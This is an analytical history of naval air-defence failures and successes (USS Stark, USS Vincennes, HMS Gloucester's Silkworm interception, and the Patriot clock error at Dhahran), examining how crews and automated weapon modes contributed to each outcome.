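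The receiver picked up the aircraft's radar. The Naval Institute puts the first lock-on, when the pilot's radar stopped searching and began tracking the ship, at 21:02. In the Pentagon narrative, the crew detected only a search signal about four minutes later and did not detect a lock-on until just before the hit. At about 21:09 an officer on Stark began a message to headquarters with "we have been locked-on to twice", and then the transmission stopped.

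The ship's heading may have blocked some of its defences. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the arc that the Phalanx could cover. According to Fandom's page, they were also in a blind spot of the second fire-control radar. A turn of 60 degrees to the right would have put the attackers directly off the ship's left side, but Sharp found that Stark held the same course from 20:58 until the second missile hit.

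### Warnings that changed no settings

In February, three months before the attack, staff officers told Stark's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, attended a briefing on 16 May about recent Iraqi anti-ship flights, and Iraqi pilots flew two more such missions on the morning of the attack. That evening, the crew of USS Coontz reported the attacking aircraft's position every three to five minutes and described it as flying a "ship attack profile".

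Stark's crew responded to nearly all of this by gathering information or passing it on. They asked the AWACS crew to confirm that the aircraft was Iraqi. When their own radar picked it up, the senior radar operator got ready to record data for a report to headquarters. When headquarters asked whether Stark had details of the track, someone replied correctly that it did and that the aircraft was an Iraqi F-1. That answer may have reassured headquarters, but the crew had reported nothing about the weapons. The most useful intervention was the captain's question from the bridge, which prompted a sailor to change the radar's range setting. This improved the radar picture but did not make the ship any readier to defend itself.

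The warning was also reassuring, because the AWACS crew had described the aircraft as "assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi", and Iraq was close to being an ally. According to the Naval Institute, Iraqi pilots had flown 330 anti-ship missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. From that record, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of the next flight attacking an American warship at 1 in 332. But that estimate does not account for the aircraft's course, which from 21:05 was almost straight at Stark.

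Moncrief had expected the aircraft to pass at a distance. At 21:02 a radar operator told him that it would come within four nautical miles, rather than the 11 the watch had assumed, but he still delayed the radio warning. *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (Time, 2012), a collection of press reports, includes a congressman's statement that Moncrief twice dismissed the suggestion to send one. The turn at 21:05 may have been easier to miss because the automatic tracker was broken and the aircraft had to be followed by hand, by a sailor who had taken over the track only four minutes earlier.

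Three days earlier, the crew of USS Coontz had handled a similar approach differently. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the ship, they asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship side-on, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The episode shows that a crew in the Gulf could prepare for a possible attack by an Iraqi aircraft without firing on it. The pilot never turned towards Coontz, so whether these preparations would have stopped an Exocet is unknown.

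### Was there time?

Brindel said that he had no warning of a missile until a lookout saw one, which left only a few seconds. That may well be true, but the crew did not need to detect a missile before changing a weapon's mode, and they had been tracking the aircraft on their own radar for eight minutes. Arming the chaff launchers took a sailor about 45 seconds, so if he had gone when the aircraft turned, he could have finished before the pilot fired.

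Brindel also told reporters that two to three minutes passed between the second radio warning and the sighting of the missile, but Sharp timed both warnings at about 21:08, after the first launch and roughly a minute before the hit. Earlier warnings might have had little effect. The pilot claimed to have heard nothing, although his superiors said he was monitoring the international radio channels. The Naval Institute argues that he could not have ignored a fire-control radar pointed at his aircraft, but Stark's crew used theirs only in the last minute.

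Sharp concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the Stark without the ship having to take the first hit. The Navy withheld this opinion from its redacted copy, but the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes it. The House staff were more cautious, saying in press reports collected by Time that no action would have ruled out a hit, but that an earlier radio warning and a turn side-on to the aircraft could have made one less likely. Both views can be right, since a system may be able to stop a missile without being certain to. Stars and Stripes (1987) reported that Les Aspin, the committee's chairman, blamed errors of omission by both the Iraqi pilot and those aboard.

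In a later letter, Brindel admitted "deficiencies in the watch" but blamed the loss mainly on radars and electronics that had not worked as advertised (*Los Angeles Times*, "Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar"). This has some support from a Navy test off Puerto Rico on 14 May, in which a sister ship and an Aegis cruiser faced simulated Exocets and the track of the incoming missile was lost at times. But poor missile detection does not explain why the Phalanx was in standby, and it gave the crew more reason to act on the aircraft, which they could see clearly.

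Sharp recommended courts martial for Brindel and Moncrief. After both men accepted responsibility, an admiral reprimanded them instead, and they left the Navy.

### Would automatic have saved the ship?

In the week after the attack, an unnamed source told the Los Angeles Times, "If they had flipped the switch to automatic, it would have worked." The source may have been right that the gun would have fired, but firing alone would not have been enough to stop both missiles.

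The gun's condition was uncertain. It had intermittently failed one of its operating tests, and technicians later traced the fault to a wrongly connected wire in the circuit that measured the gun's elevation. Brindel knew about the problem but did not file a defect report, because an officer had told him that the gun worked in "battle short", a mode that overrides protective cut-outs, and a replacement part was on order. The ship's clean daily readiness report, which an official mentioned in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, is therefore weak evidence that the gun was sound. The crew had also not fired the gun for calibration since 22 March, eight weeks before the attack, because they wrongly believed this was allowed only in an approved gunnery area. The Naval Institute found no evidence that the gun was out of action, but this does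 not show that it would have hit its target.

The Phalanx also needed a clear view of the missiles, and only the crew could turn the ship to provide it. Stopping just one missile would not have been enough. The Naval Institute attributes the casualties to the second Exocet, whose warhead exploded, but Sharp found that the first did more damage because it carried burning fuel further into the ship. Three of the dead appeared to have been killed by heat or flame from the first missile.

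An automatic setting would therefore have given Stark a chance that standby did not, but nobody can show that it would have saved the ship. If Brindel had left the gun in automatic all evening, it could have fired without anyone noticing the aircraft's turn. A plan to switch it to automatic only when an aircraft became threatening would still have depended on the watch, who missed the turn for about two minutes.

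Brindel did not leave the gun in automatic because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended him and argued that using automatic would have been a dereliction of duty, with so many friendly aircraft in the region. Iraqi and Iranian pilots had often locked their radars on to American ships and then turned away. An industry source objected that a crew could program the Phalanx to search only for objects moving at a missile's speed. That would protect helicopters and boats, but a fast jet can match the speed of an Exocet. The gun's short range offered more protection, since it could not have hit an aircraft passing four nautical miles away. But Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and later accidents with Phalanx guns in automatic showed that Brindel's worry was reasonable.

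In 1988 Brindel gave another reason for restraint. He said that an American ship had come close to shooting down an Iranian airliner full of pilgrims in about 1985, after an AWACS crew passed on false information, and that senior officials had impressed the lesson on every captain in the Gulf. The Navy could not immediately confirm the story. The written rules allowed a captain to defend his ship and stated that American forces did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The Naval Institute replies that having authority to act is different from being expected to use it, and that commanders in the Gulf worried more about mines and political incidents than about air attack.

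These are good reasons not to leave a Phalanx in automatic on a routine patrol, but they do not justify standby. Manual mode would have protected friendly aircraft just as well. The radar would also have been searching, and an alarm might have warned the crew of the missile. But the operator was away, so someone else would still have had to reach the controls and fire within seconds.

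## USS Vincennes, 1988: an overloaded crew misreads correct data

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack, although the ship's Aegis system correctly recorded it climbing from take-off until the missiles hit.

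Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. The US Department of Defense released his report, with his superiors' comments, as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The report compares the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship. The tapes preserved the radar tracks and many of the operators' button presses, but not what the captain and his senior air-defence officer did at their own consoles.

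### The gunfight and the airliner

Vincennes was already in a battle when the airliner took off. At about 09:45 local time, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. At 10:13, Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on boats that had turned towards them. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, at 10:17, from Bandar Abbas, which airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Three minutes later, a round jammed in Vincennes's forward gun. To aim the other gun, the crew turned the ship sharply at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the operations room.

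Captain Will Rogers had reasons to expect an air attack. After the attack on Stark, commanders had told captains they could respond before being shot at. Intelligence officers had warned of Iranian action around the 4 July weekend. At least one F-14 had moved to Bandar Abbas eight days earlier, and Iranian fighters had taken off from there during a sea battle in April.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | Event |
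|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Aegis detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew send the first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 28 | about 7,000 | Vincennes tells the regional commander it will fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turns away; he agrees but orders a warning first |
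| 10:22 | 20 | about 10,000 | Rogers holds fire, because nobody has detected a fighter's radar |
| 10:23:45 | 15 | over 11,000 | Reports of falling altitude begin shortly afterwards |
| 10:24:05 | about 11 | over 12,000 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Rogers had known for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds that the aircraft might be a threat, but he spent most of that time watching the boats. The ship was in consent mode for this shot.

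### How an airliner became an F-14

Only military aircraft use IFF Mode II, while both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 answered in Mode III, with the code 6760, throughout the flight. But the sailor in charge of identification saw a Mode II reply, code 1100, on a separate display. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code, and he announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit.

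Fogarty attributed the reply to another aircraft. The separate display showed replies only from a band of distances that the operator set by hand, and the band did not move with the selected track. The operator had selected the airliner over Bandar Abbas and left the band there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Layers of air over the Gulf were carrying signals unusually far that morning, so a military aircraft on the runway could have answered. Nobody identified that aircraft, and the reviewing officers called the explanation possible or plausible. The main Aegis computer, which ties each reply to a track, held only the civilian code for the airliner.

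The crew also missed or discounted other evidence that the flight was civilian. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Bandar Abbas and Dubai are in different time zones. The airliner was inside its airway, which was 20 nautical miles wide, but more than three nautical miles from the centre. Rogers found this suspicious because the airliners he had seen kept to the middle. His air-defence officer's display showed the whole airway as a single line.

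The crew also read the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility. Airliners did not normally answer on the military distress frequency, which carried about half the warnings. The warnings on the civilian frequency addressed an unidentified aircraft by its course and speed, so a pilot might not have known they were for him. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening, because he was busy with the climb and two sets of air traffic controllers. Those controllers could have told the crew what the aircraft was, but American ships in the Gulf each had one radio for civilian frequencies, tuned to the distress channel, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour.

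Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the false F-14 report was not critical. Standing orders required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", and he thought Rogers would have had to treat a track with that label the same way as an F-14. His point about the orders is fair, and General George Crist, the regional commander-in-chief, then set out to correct them. But a crew told that a track is "unknown" has a reason to keep looking for evidence, and most of the people in the operations room stopped looking once they had heard "F-14".

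### Climbing on the tapes, descending in the reports

Rogers heard correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who managed the tracks, began to report that it was descending. Several other operators later testified to a low or falling altitude, and one remembered 7,800 feet at 10 nautical miles, where Aegis had recorded 12,950 feet. During the same minute, the ship's computer was sending the correct, rising altitude to other ships by data link.

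Fogarty could not fully explain the reports. He brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. The coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 on an attack run, and an attacking aircraft would be expected to descend. Their explanation is plausible, but the specialists reached Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed, so they were interpreting testimony already given.

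Fogarty also raised the simpler possibility that the coordinator misread his console and gave the distance as the altitude, or that he called out distances and others took them for altitudes. An approaching aircraft's distance falls steadily, so either mistake would have sounded like a descent. The remembered altitude of 7,800 feet may have a different cause, because the airliner fell through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit.

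The data link's design may have added to the confusion. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship had given it. About three minutes later, a British destroyer's system used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who entered the old number would have seen that aircraft's details, and one operator did select it for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and the identification supervisor later remembered the airliner at 445 knots, when it was doing about 380. Fogarty found that the two aircraft never shared a number at the same time, and 4474 was no longer in the system before the last reports of a descent. A mix-up might explain some of the false memories, but probably not what the coordinator told the captain in the final half-minute.

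The reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, since even an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. The crew's error was the opposite of automation bias, because they trusted one another over the computer. Even so, the computer could not have cleared the aircraft by itself, because Aegis could not recognise an aircraft's type and displayed whatever identity a person had entered.

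### Why nobody checked

An officer could have exposed the error by selecting the track on his console, reading its altitude and comparing it with an earlier reading. He would have had to make the comparison himself because the console showed only the current altitude, with no trend. The four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used showed course and speed but could not show altitude in real time. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the screens, and Crowe suggested that they also show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending".

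Rogers did not normally read the console figures himself. For the Gulf deployment he had moved his best air-defence officer, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, to the seat beside him. Lustig had to advise on the air threat for both the ship and the force while talking to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over Lustig's usual job of coordinating the ship's air defence, but in practice did little more than operate a console. Crist concluded that this had removed a second check on what Rogers heard. Lustig later said he had accepted the reports because "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

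The voice circuit made checking harder. It was meant for a few senior positions, but many others had joined it, and the sound became so poor that the crew had to switch between two circuits. The coordinator feared that the gunfight was making the officers forget the aircraft, so he repeated his warning in every gap, and by the end he was shouting. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it, but nobody followed it up.

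Overload also delayed the launch. One operator pressed the button to request a fire-control radar more than 20 times because the coordinating officer had not completed the authorisation. That officer repeatedly pressed "engage" when the console was prompting him to select a weapon. He pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. If the aircraft had been an F-14, the same confusion could have left the ship less time to defend itself.

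### What the crew of USS Sides saw

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, had its own radar and IFF equipment. Its crew saw the aircraft climb and read a Mode III code in the 6700s. Two of them judged it to be a "Haj" flight, the sailors' name for the regular Iran Air service. They said they told the tactical action officer, but he did not remember hearing it.

Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, separately decided that the aircraft was no threat because its course would take it past his ship, nobody had detected a fighter's radar, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had been harmless. He noted a height of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, he learned only after the shootdown that his specialists had correctly identified the civilian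 transponder.

Two messages therefore failed to get through, one inside Sides and one between the ships. The investigators' timeline has no call from Sides questioning the F-14 label, although the frigate's crew broadcast a last warning to the aircraft. Vincennes had taken tactical control of Sides about three minutes before it launched the missiles, which may have made a challenge less likely. Carlson's judgement was also easier, since his ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it. Still, his crew's readings came from separate sensors and could have corrected the picture on Vincennes.

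The regional commander could not check the crew's report that the aircraft was an F-14, because his flagship in Bahrain had no working data link. He approved the attack on the basis of that report, so his approval was a dependent failure, caused by the crew's own error.

### The captain's conduct and the Navy's reply

Carlson became one of the cruiser's main critics. He wrote in a 1989 article, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, that the ship's aggressive behaviour had earned it the nickname "Robo Cruiser". He had watched the ship for a month before the shootdown and thought restraint was "not her long suit". Critics also object to the ship's position. Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight and was about a mile from the centre of the airway when Rogers fired.

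President Reagan called the shootdown "a proper defensive action" the same day (Reagan Library, 1988). The official investigation later acknowledged mistakes but found no culpable conduct. Fogarty concluded that the boats had fired first and that the rules allowed ships to pursue attackers into Iranian waters as long as the attackers remained an imminent threat. Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off until the boats approached him again. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for starting the fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Rogers also put most of the blame on Iran when he returned home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crew That Downed Iran Airliner Returns*.

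The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named Lustig as the officer the investigation faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Crist had censured one officer, but the defence secretary ordered the censure withdrawn. The officer's name is blacked out in the US Department of Defense's archive copy.

Overload and the captain's conduct can both help explain the shootdown. Critics have a strong case that Rogers contributed to the overload, because staying in a high-speed fight with small boats created much of the work that left him no time for the aircraft. Aggression explains the final minutes less well, since it does not account for sailors reporting a descent that never happened, and Rogers waited to fire until the aircraft was about 11 nautical miles away, although he had permission to fire at 20.

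### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The Vincennes and Stark incidents led the Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), according to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris. The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego and a Navy training centre in Orlando ran it jointly. Their main tool was a six-station simulator of an Aegis operations room, in which Navy officers worked through air-defence scenarios.

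Some of the work was on displays. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype that gathered the information an officer would otherwise have to piece together from several readouts. One panel plotted a track's height against its distance as it approached, which would have made Flight 655's climb obvious. Another listed the evidence for and against the track being a threat.

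Eight experienced Navy teams worked through simulated scenarios with the prototype and with their usual equipment alone. With the prototype, they needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical aircraft early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These gains are most relevant to the failure aboard Stark, where the watch missed an aircraft's turn. They are weaker evidence about Vincennes, because a crew that defends itself more readily may be no less likely to fire at an airliner.

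In other experiments, researchers tested training by simulating a five-member Aegis command team and studying how teams adapt their coordination as a situation changes. In one experiment, training had a significant effect on team performance, but the researchers found no conclusive effect from the level of stress. Stress in a simulator is much milder than in a gunfight, so this result neither refutes nor supports Fogarty's account. The programme did not end such mistakes. In 2024, the crew of another Aegis cruiser shot down an American fighter.

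After seven years of research, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* to test the displays and the training together. McCarthy and colleagues turned the findings into a self-paced course for sailors to take aboard ship, at a time when smaller budgets and crews were moving more of the Navy's training to sea.

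## The missile attack on USS Missouri, 1991

Before dawn on 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, Iraqi troops in Kuwait fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of ships around the American battleship USS Missouri. One fell into the sea. An officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester had about a minute to decide whether the other was a missile or an American aircraft returning from a raid. He decided it was a missile, and Gloucester shot it down with Sea Dart missiles. On the same day, an automatic Phalanx gun on the American frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff that Missouri had launched, and some of the rounds hit the battleship.

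### The interception

Missouri was shelling the coast to make the Iraqis expect a landing. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the Iraqis launched the missiles at about 04:52, just after Marine helicopters had flown towards the shore and turned back. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)* states that the surviving missile flew at 605 knots and a height of 375 feet.

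According to the British commander's despatch, published in The Gazette, Gloucester's radar picked up a fast contact as it left the coastline 21 miles to the west. In less than a minute, the operations room team judged it to be a Silkworm and fired two Sea Darts.

The missile was flying at Missouri, and the allied ships were closing to within 10 miles of the coast. At 605 knots, it would take just over two minutes to cover 21 nautical miles, but if Missouri was 10 nautical miles out, it would reach the ship about a minute after crossing the shore. Gloucester's team therefore probably used most of the time they had. Last Stand on Zombie Island, a history blog, says the missile hit the water about 700 yards from the battleship, which also suggests a narrow margin.

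Gloucester belonged to the same class as HMS Sheffield and had the same main weapon, the Sea Dart missile. The tracking radar still had to lock on to the target, and a person still had to decide to fire. After launch, the missile homed on radar energy reflected from the target.

The Silkworm was an easier target than the Exocet that hit Sheffield because it was much bigger and flew far higher. By the horizon formula, a radar 20 metres above the sea has a line of sight to a missile at 375 feet (114 metres) from about 62 kilometres, compared with 27 kilometres for one at 4 metres.

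Whether the interception saved Missouri is less certain. A Navy history released by the Department of Defense says the missile was headed straight for the battleship. But the caption to a Naval History and Heritage Command painting, *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, says flares and chaff confused the missile, which crossed close astern of Missouri before Gloucester shot it down. If the caption is right, the missile had already missed the battleship, although it might still have hit another ship. In either case, the officer had identified the missile correctly.

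### Missile or returning bomber?

The best-known account of the officer's problem is in *Sources of Power* (1998) by Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure. Klein describes how Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, Gloucester's air-warfare officer, was watching a search radar that showed a contact's position but not its height. American A-6 Intruder bombers had been returning from raids over Kuwait on much the same path. Klein reports that their blips looked like this one and moved at a similar speed, and that the pilots often had their identification (IFF) equipment switched off. The lack of an IFF reply was therefore little help to Riley in identifying the contact. Even so, he believed almost at once that it was a missile.

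Riley thought he had seen the missile accelerate as it left the coast. People who studied the radar recordings afterwards found no acceleration, and nothing else that clearly distinguished the blip from an aircraft's. Klein and his colleagues then proposed that Riley had unconsciously responded to the missile's height.

Their argument starts with radar clutter from the land, which can hide a low object. The Intruders flew higher than the missile, so their blips usually appeared close to the shore. The missile stayed hidden for longer and first appeared further out to sea. Someone used to the Intruders could have thought that the missile had covered the distance from the shore unusually fast. On this view, Riley's impression of acceleration was mistaken, but it came from a real difference in where the missile and the aircraft first appeared on the screen.

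The geometry is compatible with this. At 21 nautical miles (39 kilometres), the missile was well inside the 62-kilometre horizon, so the earth's curve was not hiding it, though clutter could have been. The recorded speed fits Klein's account less well. An Intruder's published top speed is about 560 knots, and a returning bomber would normally fly slower. If the missile flew at 605 knots, its speed may also have given Riley a clue, but he would have needed several radar sweeps to notice it, because a difference of 45 knots moves a blip by only a quarter of a nautical mile in 20 seconds.

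### How far to trust the explanation

Klein's explanation is plausible, but he and his colleagues worked it out after they knew that Riley had been right. If the contact had been an Intruder, investigators could have used the same late-appearing blip to explain why he was wrong. The coordinator on USS Vincennes had also been sure of what he was watching, and the specialists who studied his error called it "scenario fulfillment". Since both men felt certain, their certainty does not show which of them was right.

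Riley had watched many Intruders return but had no comparable experience of Silkworms. He could therefore have learned to notice when a contact did not look like a normal returning Intruder, but he might not have been able to tell a missile from a bomber flying unusually low, perhaps because it was damaged.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 20 contacts on that path was a missile, and that a missile was ten times as likely as an aircraft to appear late. A contact that appeared late would then have about a 1 in 3 chance of being a missile. That would justify firing chaff but would be weak grounds for shooting at what might be an American crew.

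Riley had other grounds for suspicion. The allies knew that Silkworms threatened the ships. The Naval History and Heritage Command records that nine days earlier, Army helicopter crews flying from Jarrett had found that bombers had failed to destroy the missiles at one coastal site. The feigned landing also gave the Iraqis a reason to fire that night. The War Zone reports that the crew of an Intruder saw two plumes rise from the launch site. If the crew's report reached Gloucester before Riley decided, his judgement is much easier to explain, but The Gazette's despatch mentions only the ship's own radar.

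Other crews treated the contact as a missile too. Jarrett's crew and a helicopter launched decoys, and an announcement over Missouri's loudspeakers warned of an incoming missile. They didn't need to be as sure as Riley, since a decoy does no harm to a friendly aircraft. But their reaction makes it unlikely that only Riley suspected an attack.

According to Klein, the tracking radar also gave Riley a height reading before he fired, though late in the minute. This reading would have been the best evidence that the contact was not a normal returning bomber, a distinction he could not make from the search display. Waiting for it before starting the engagement would have taken time he could not spare. His early suspicion may therefore have helped most by getting the engagement started promptly, and the height reading then made it safer to finish.

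Researchers could test the clutter explanation by showing experienced radar operators unlabelled recordings of approaching missiles and aircraft. If the operators could tell them apart by where the blips first appeared, the explanation would be much stronger. Klein's evidence comes from interviews and a reconstruction of one event, so his explanation is a good hypothesis about how Riley knew the blip was a missile, but it does not show how well officers like him can tell the difference.

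### What Jarrett's gun did

The accounts of the Phalanx incident agree on the date and on the gun's target, but they differ on when it fired and why.

*TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, from the Department of Defense's investigation of depleted uranium exposure among soldiers, places the burst during the Silkworm engagement. In that account, Jarrett was two to three miles off Missouri's port side, with its Phalanx in automatic, when the gun "malfunctioned" and fired a short burst at Missouri's chaff. The War Zone describes a separate false alarm that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. The crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned of a probable missile. Missouri's crew launched chaff, which fell between the battleship and Jarrett, and Jarrett's Phalanx locked on to it.

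| Account | When the gun fired | Mode | Damage to Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars and Stripes, August 1991 | 25 February, no time given | Not stated | Superficial, no casualties |
| Department of Defense | During the Silkworm attack | Automatic | About four hits, one through a bulkhead; no casualties |
| The War Zone | That afternoon | Automatic | Superficial |
| Naval History and Heritage Command's history of Jarrett | Burst not mentioned | Not stated | Not mentioned |

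Both accounts that discuss the mode agree that it was automatic, which is fairly good evidence. The damage is also reasonably clear. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck above the deck where Japan had surrendered in 1945. Most had lost so much energy that they only dented the metal and bounced off, but one went through the thin upper part of the bulkhead and crossed a guest berth without hurting anyone. Some popular accounts say a sailor was wounded, but both official statements contradict this.

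The timing is harder to settle. According to its notes, the Department of Defense based its version on a 1998 interview with the executive officer and a news release from August 1991. Its investigators wanted to know who might have been exposed to depleted uranium, so the exact order of events mattered less to them. The War Zone's version appeared more than 30 years after the war, but it is more specific and fits video from inside Missouri in which the crew brace for a missile twice. The afternoon seems somewhat more likely, though the ships' logs would be much better evidence than either account.

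It is also unclear whether the gun malfunctioned. A cloud of chaff drifts with the wind and should be too slow to meet the Phalanx's firing criteria, so firing at one would suggest a fault or a badly chosen speed threshold. But Stars and Stripes reported that the gun fired at a chaff rocket, and a rocket flying towards Jarrett might have met all the criteria. In that case the gun worked as programmed, and the program had no way to identify a friendly decoy.

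### A person and a gun on the same day

Riley used information from outside the radar picture, such as where friendly aircraft normally flew and what the Iraqis were likely to do, while Jarrett's Phalanx had only its own radar data and a few rules. Such information gives a trained supervisor an advantage if there is time to use it. A person watching the Phalanx could hardly have stopped a short burst that began within seconds of the chaff appearing.

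The key decision on Jarrett came earlier, when someone put or left the gun in automatic with a friendly ship a few miles away in its possible line of fire. There were good reasons to use automatic mode while Silkworms threatened the ships. Missouri's crew switched their four Phalanxes from standby to automatic during the morning attack, which nobody had done on USS Stark. According to The War Zone, none of the four fired. A crew can reduce the danger to nearby ships by blocking the gun from firing in certain directions, but this leaves a gap in the defence against missiles.

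If the burst did come in the afternoon, people compare less favourably with the automated system. In that case, someone on Exeter mistook smoke for a sign of a missile launch, and that mistake led Missouri's crew to fire the chaff that set off Jarrett's gun. The gun's automatic response was also a failure, but it would not have happened without the false warning.

### Why one interception gives no success rate

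*Modern Naval Battles* (2018), a blog article on later attacks in the Red Sea, counts Gloucester's interception of an anti-ship missile as the only successful one in combat before 2016. One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any level of reliability, since even a crew that usually failed could have succeeded on its only attempt, with a chance of 1 in 10 if its success rate were 10%. Laplace's rule gives a 2 in 3 chance of success next time, but with so little data that figure comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption.

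The case is also famous because it went well. A fair estimate would need every occasion on which a supervisor faced a similar contact, including missiles that nobody engaged and friendly aircraft that supervisors correctly left alone. On the same day, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming ballistic missile. Gloucester's team apparently let the returning Intruders pass unharmed, which is evidence of good judgement, but there is no published count of such aircraft.

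The crew of HMS Cardiff, another destroyer of the same class, made the opposite error with Sea Dart during the Falklands War. They shot down a British Army helicopter, killing the soldiers aboard, according to Defense Media Network.

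## Patriot in 1991 and 2003: a missed missile and two friendly aircraft shot down

In 1991, on the day HMS Gloucester shot down the Silkworm, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. No official account blames an absent crew for any of the three events. The crew at Dhahran had no target to act on, and in 2003 the system had classified the friendly aircraft as missiles.

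### Dhahran: a clock that drifted

Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to change position every few hours. In the Gulf, crews ran their batteries in one place for days, against Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, shows how these conditions exposed a software error. The auditors checked the Army's explanation against the program code.

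A Patriot radar first searches a wide area. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be next and processes echoes only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirms the target, and the system can then track and engage it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time moves the gate.

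The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. The computer had to convert this count into seconds, using registers that held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer dropped the remaining digits. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 95 billionths of a second for every tenth counted. In 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million tenths:

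3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds = 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. The table gives GAO's figures for different running times.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances assume a target flying at about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second, which would make the last shift in the table about 575 metres. Either shift was far too large for the system to track the missile. The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which would take about 20 hours. Israeli measurements had shown a 20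 per cent shift after 8 hours. If that is the 55 metres in the table, the gate was about 275 metres across, and at Dhahran it was off by two and a half times its width.

A slow clock does not always cause such an error, because if two times are wrong by the same amount, the errors cancel when the computer subtracts one from the other. By common accounts, the Patriot's errors failed to cancel because programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into only some parts of the software.

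### Why nobody corrected the error

GAO does not describe the crew's screens that night, but its account of the software implies that the crew had no track to engage. *Patriot Wars*, by the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017), says that Patriot crews used automatic mode against Scuds. The crew's power to veto a shot could not help when the system failed to fire. Consent mode would not have helped either, because the computer had no shot to recommend.

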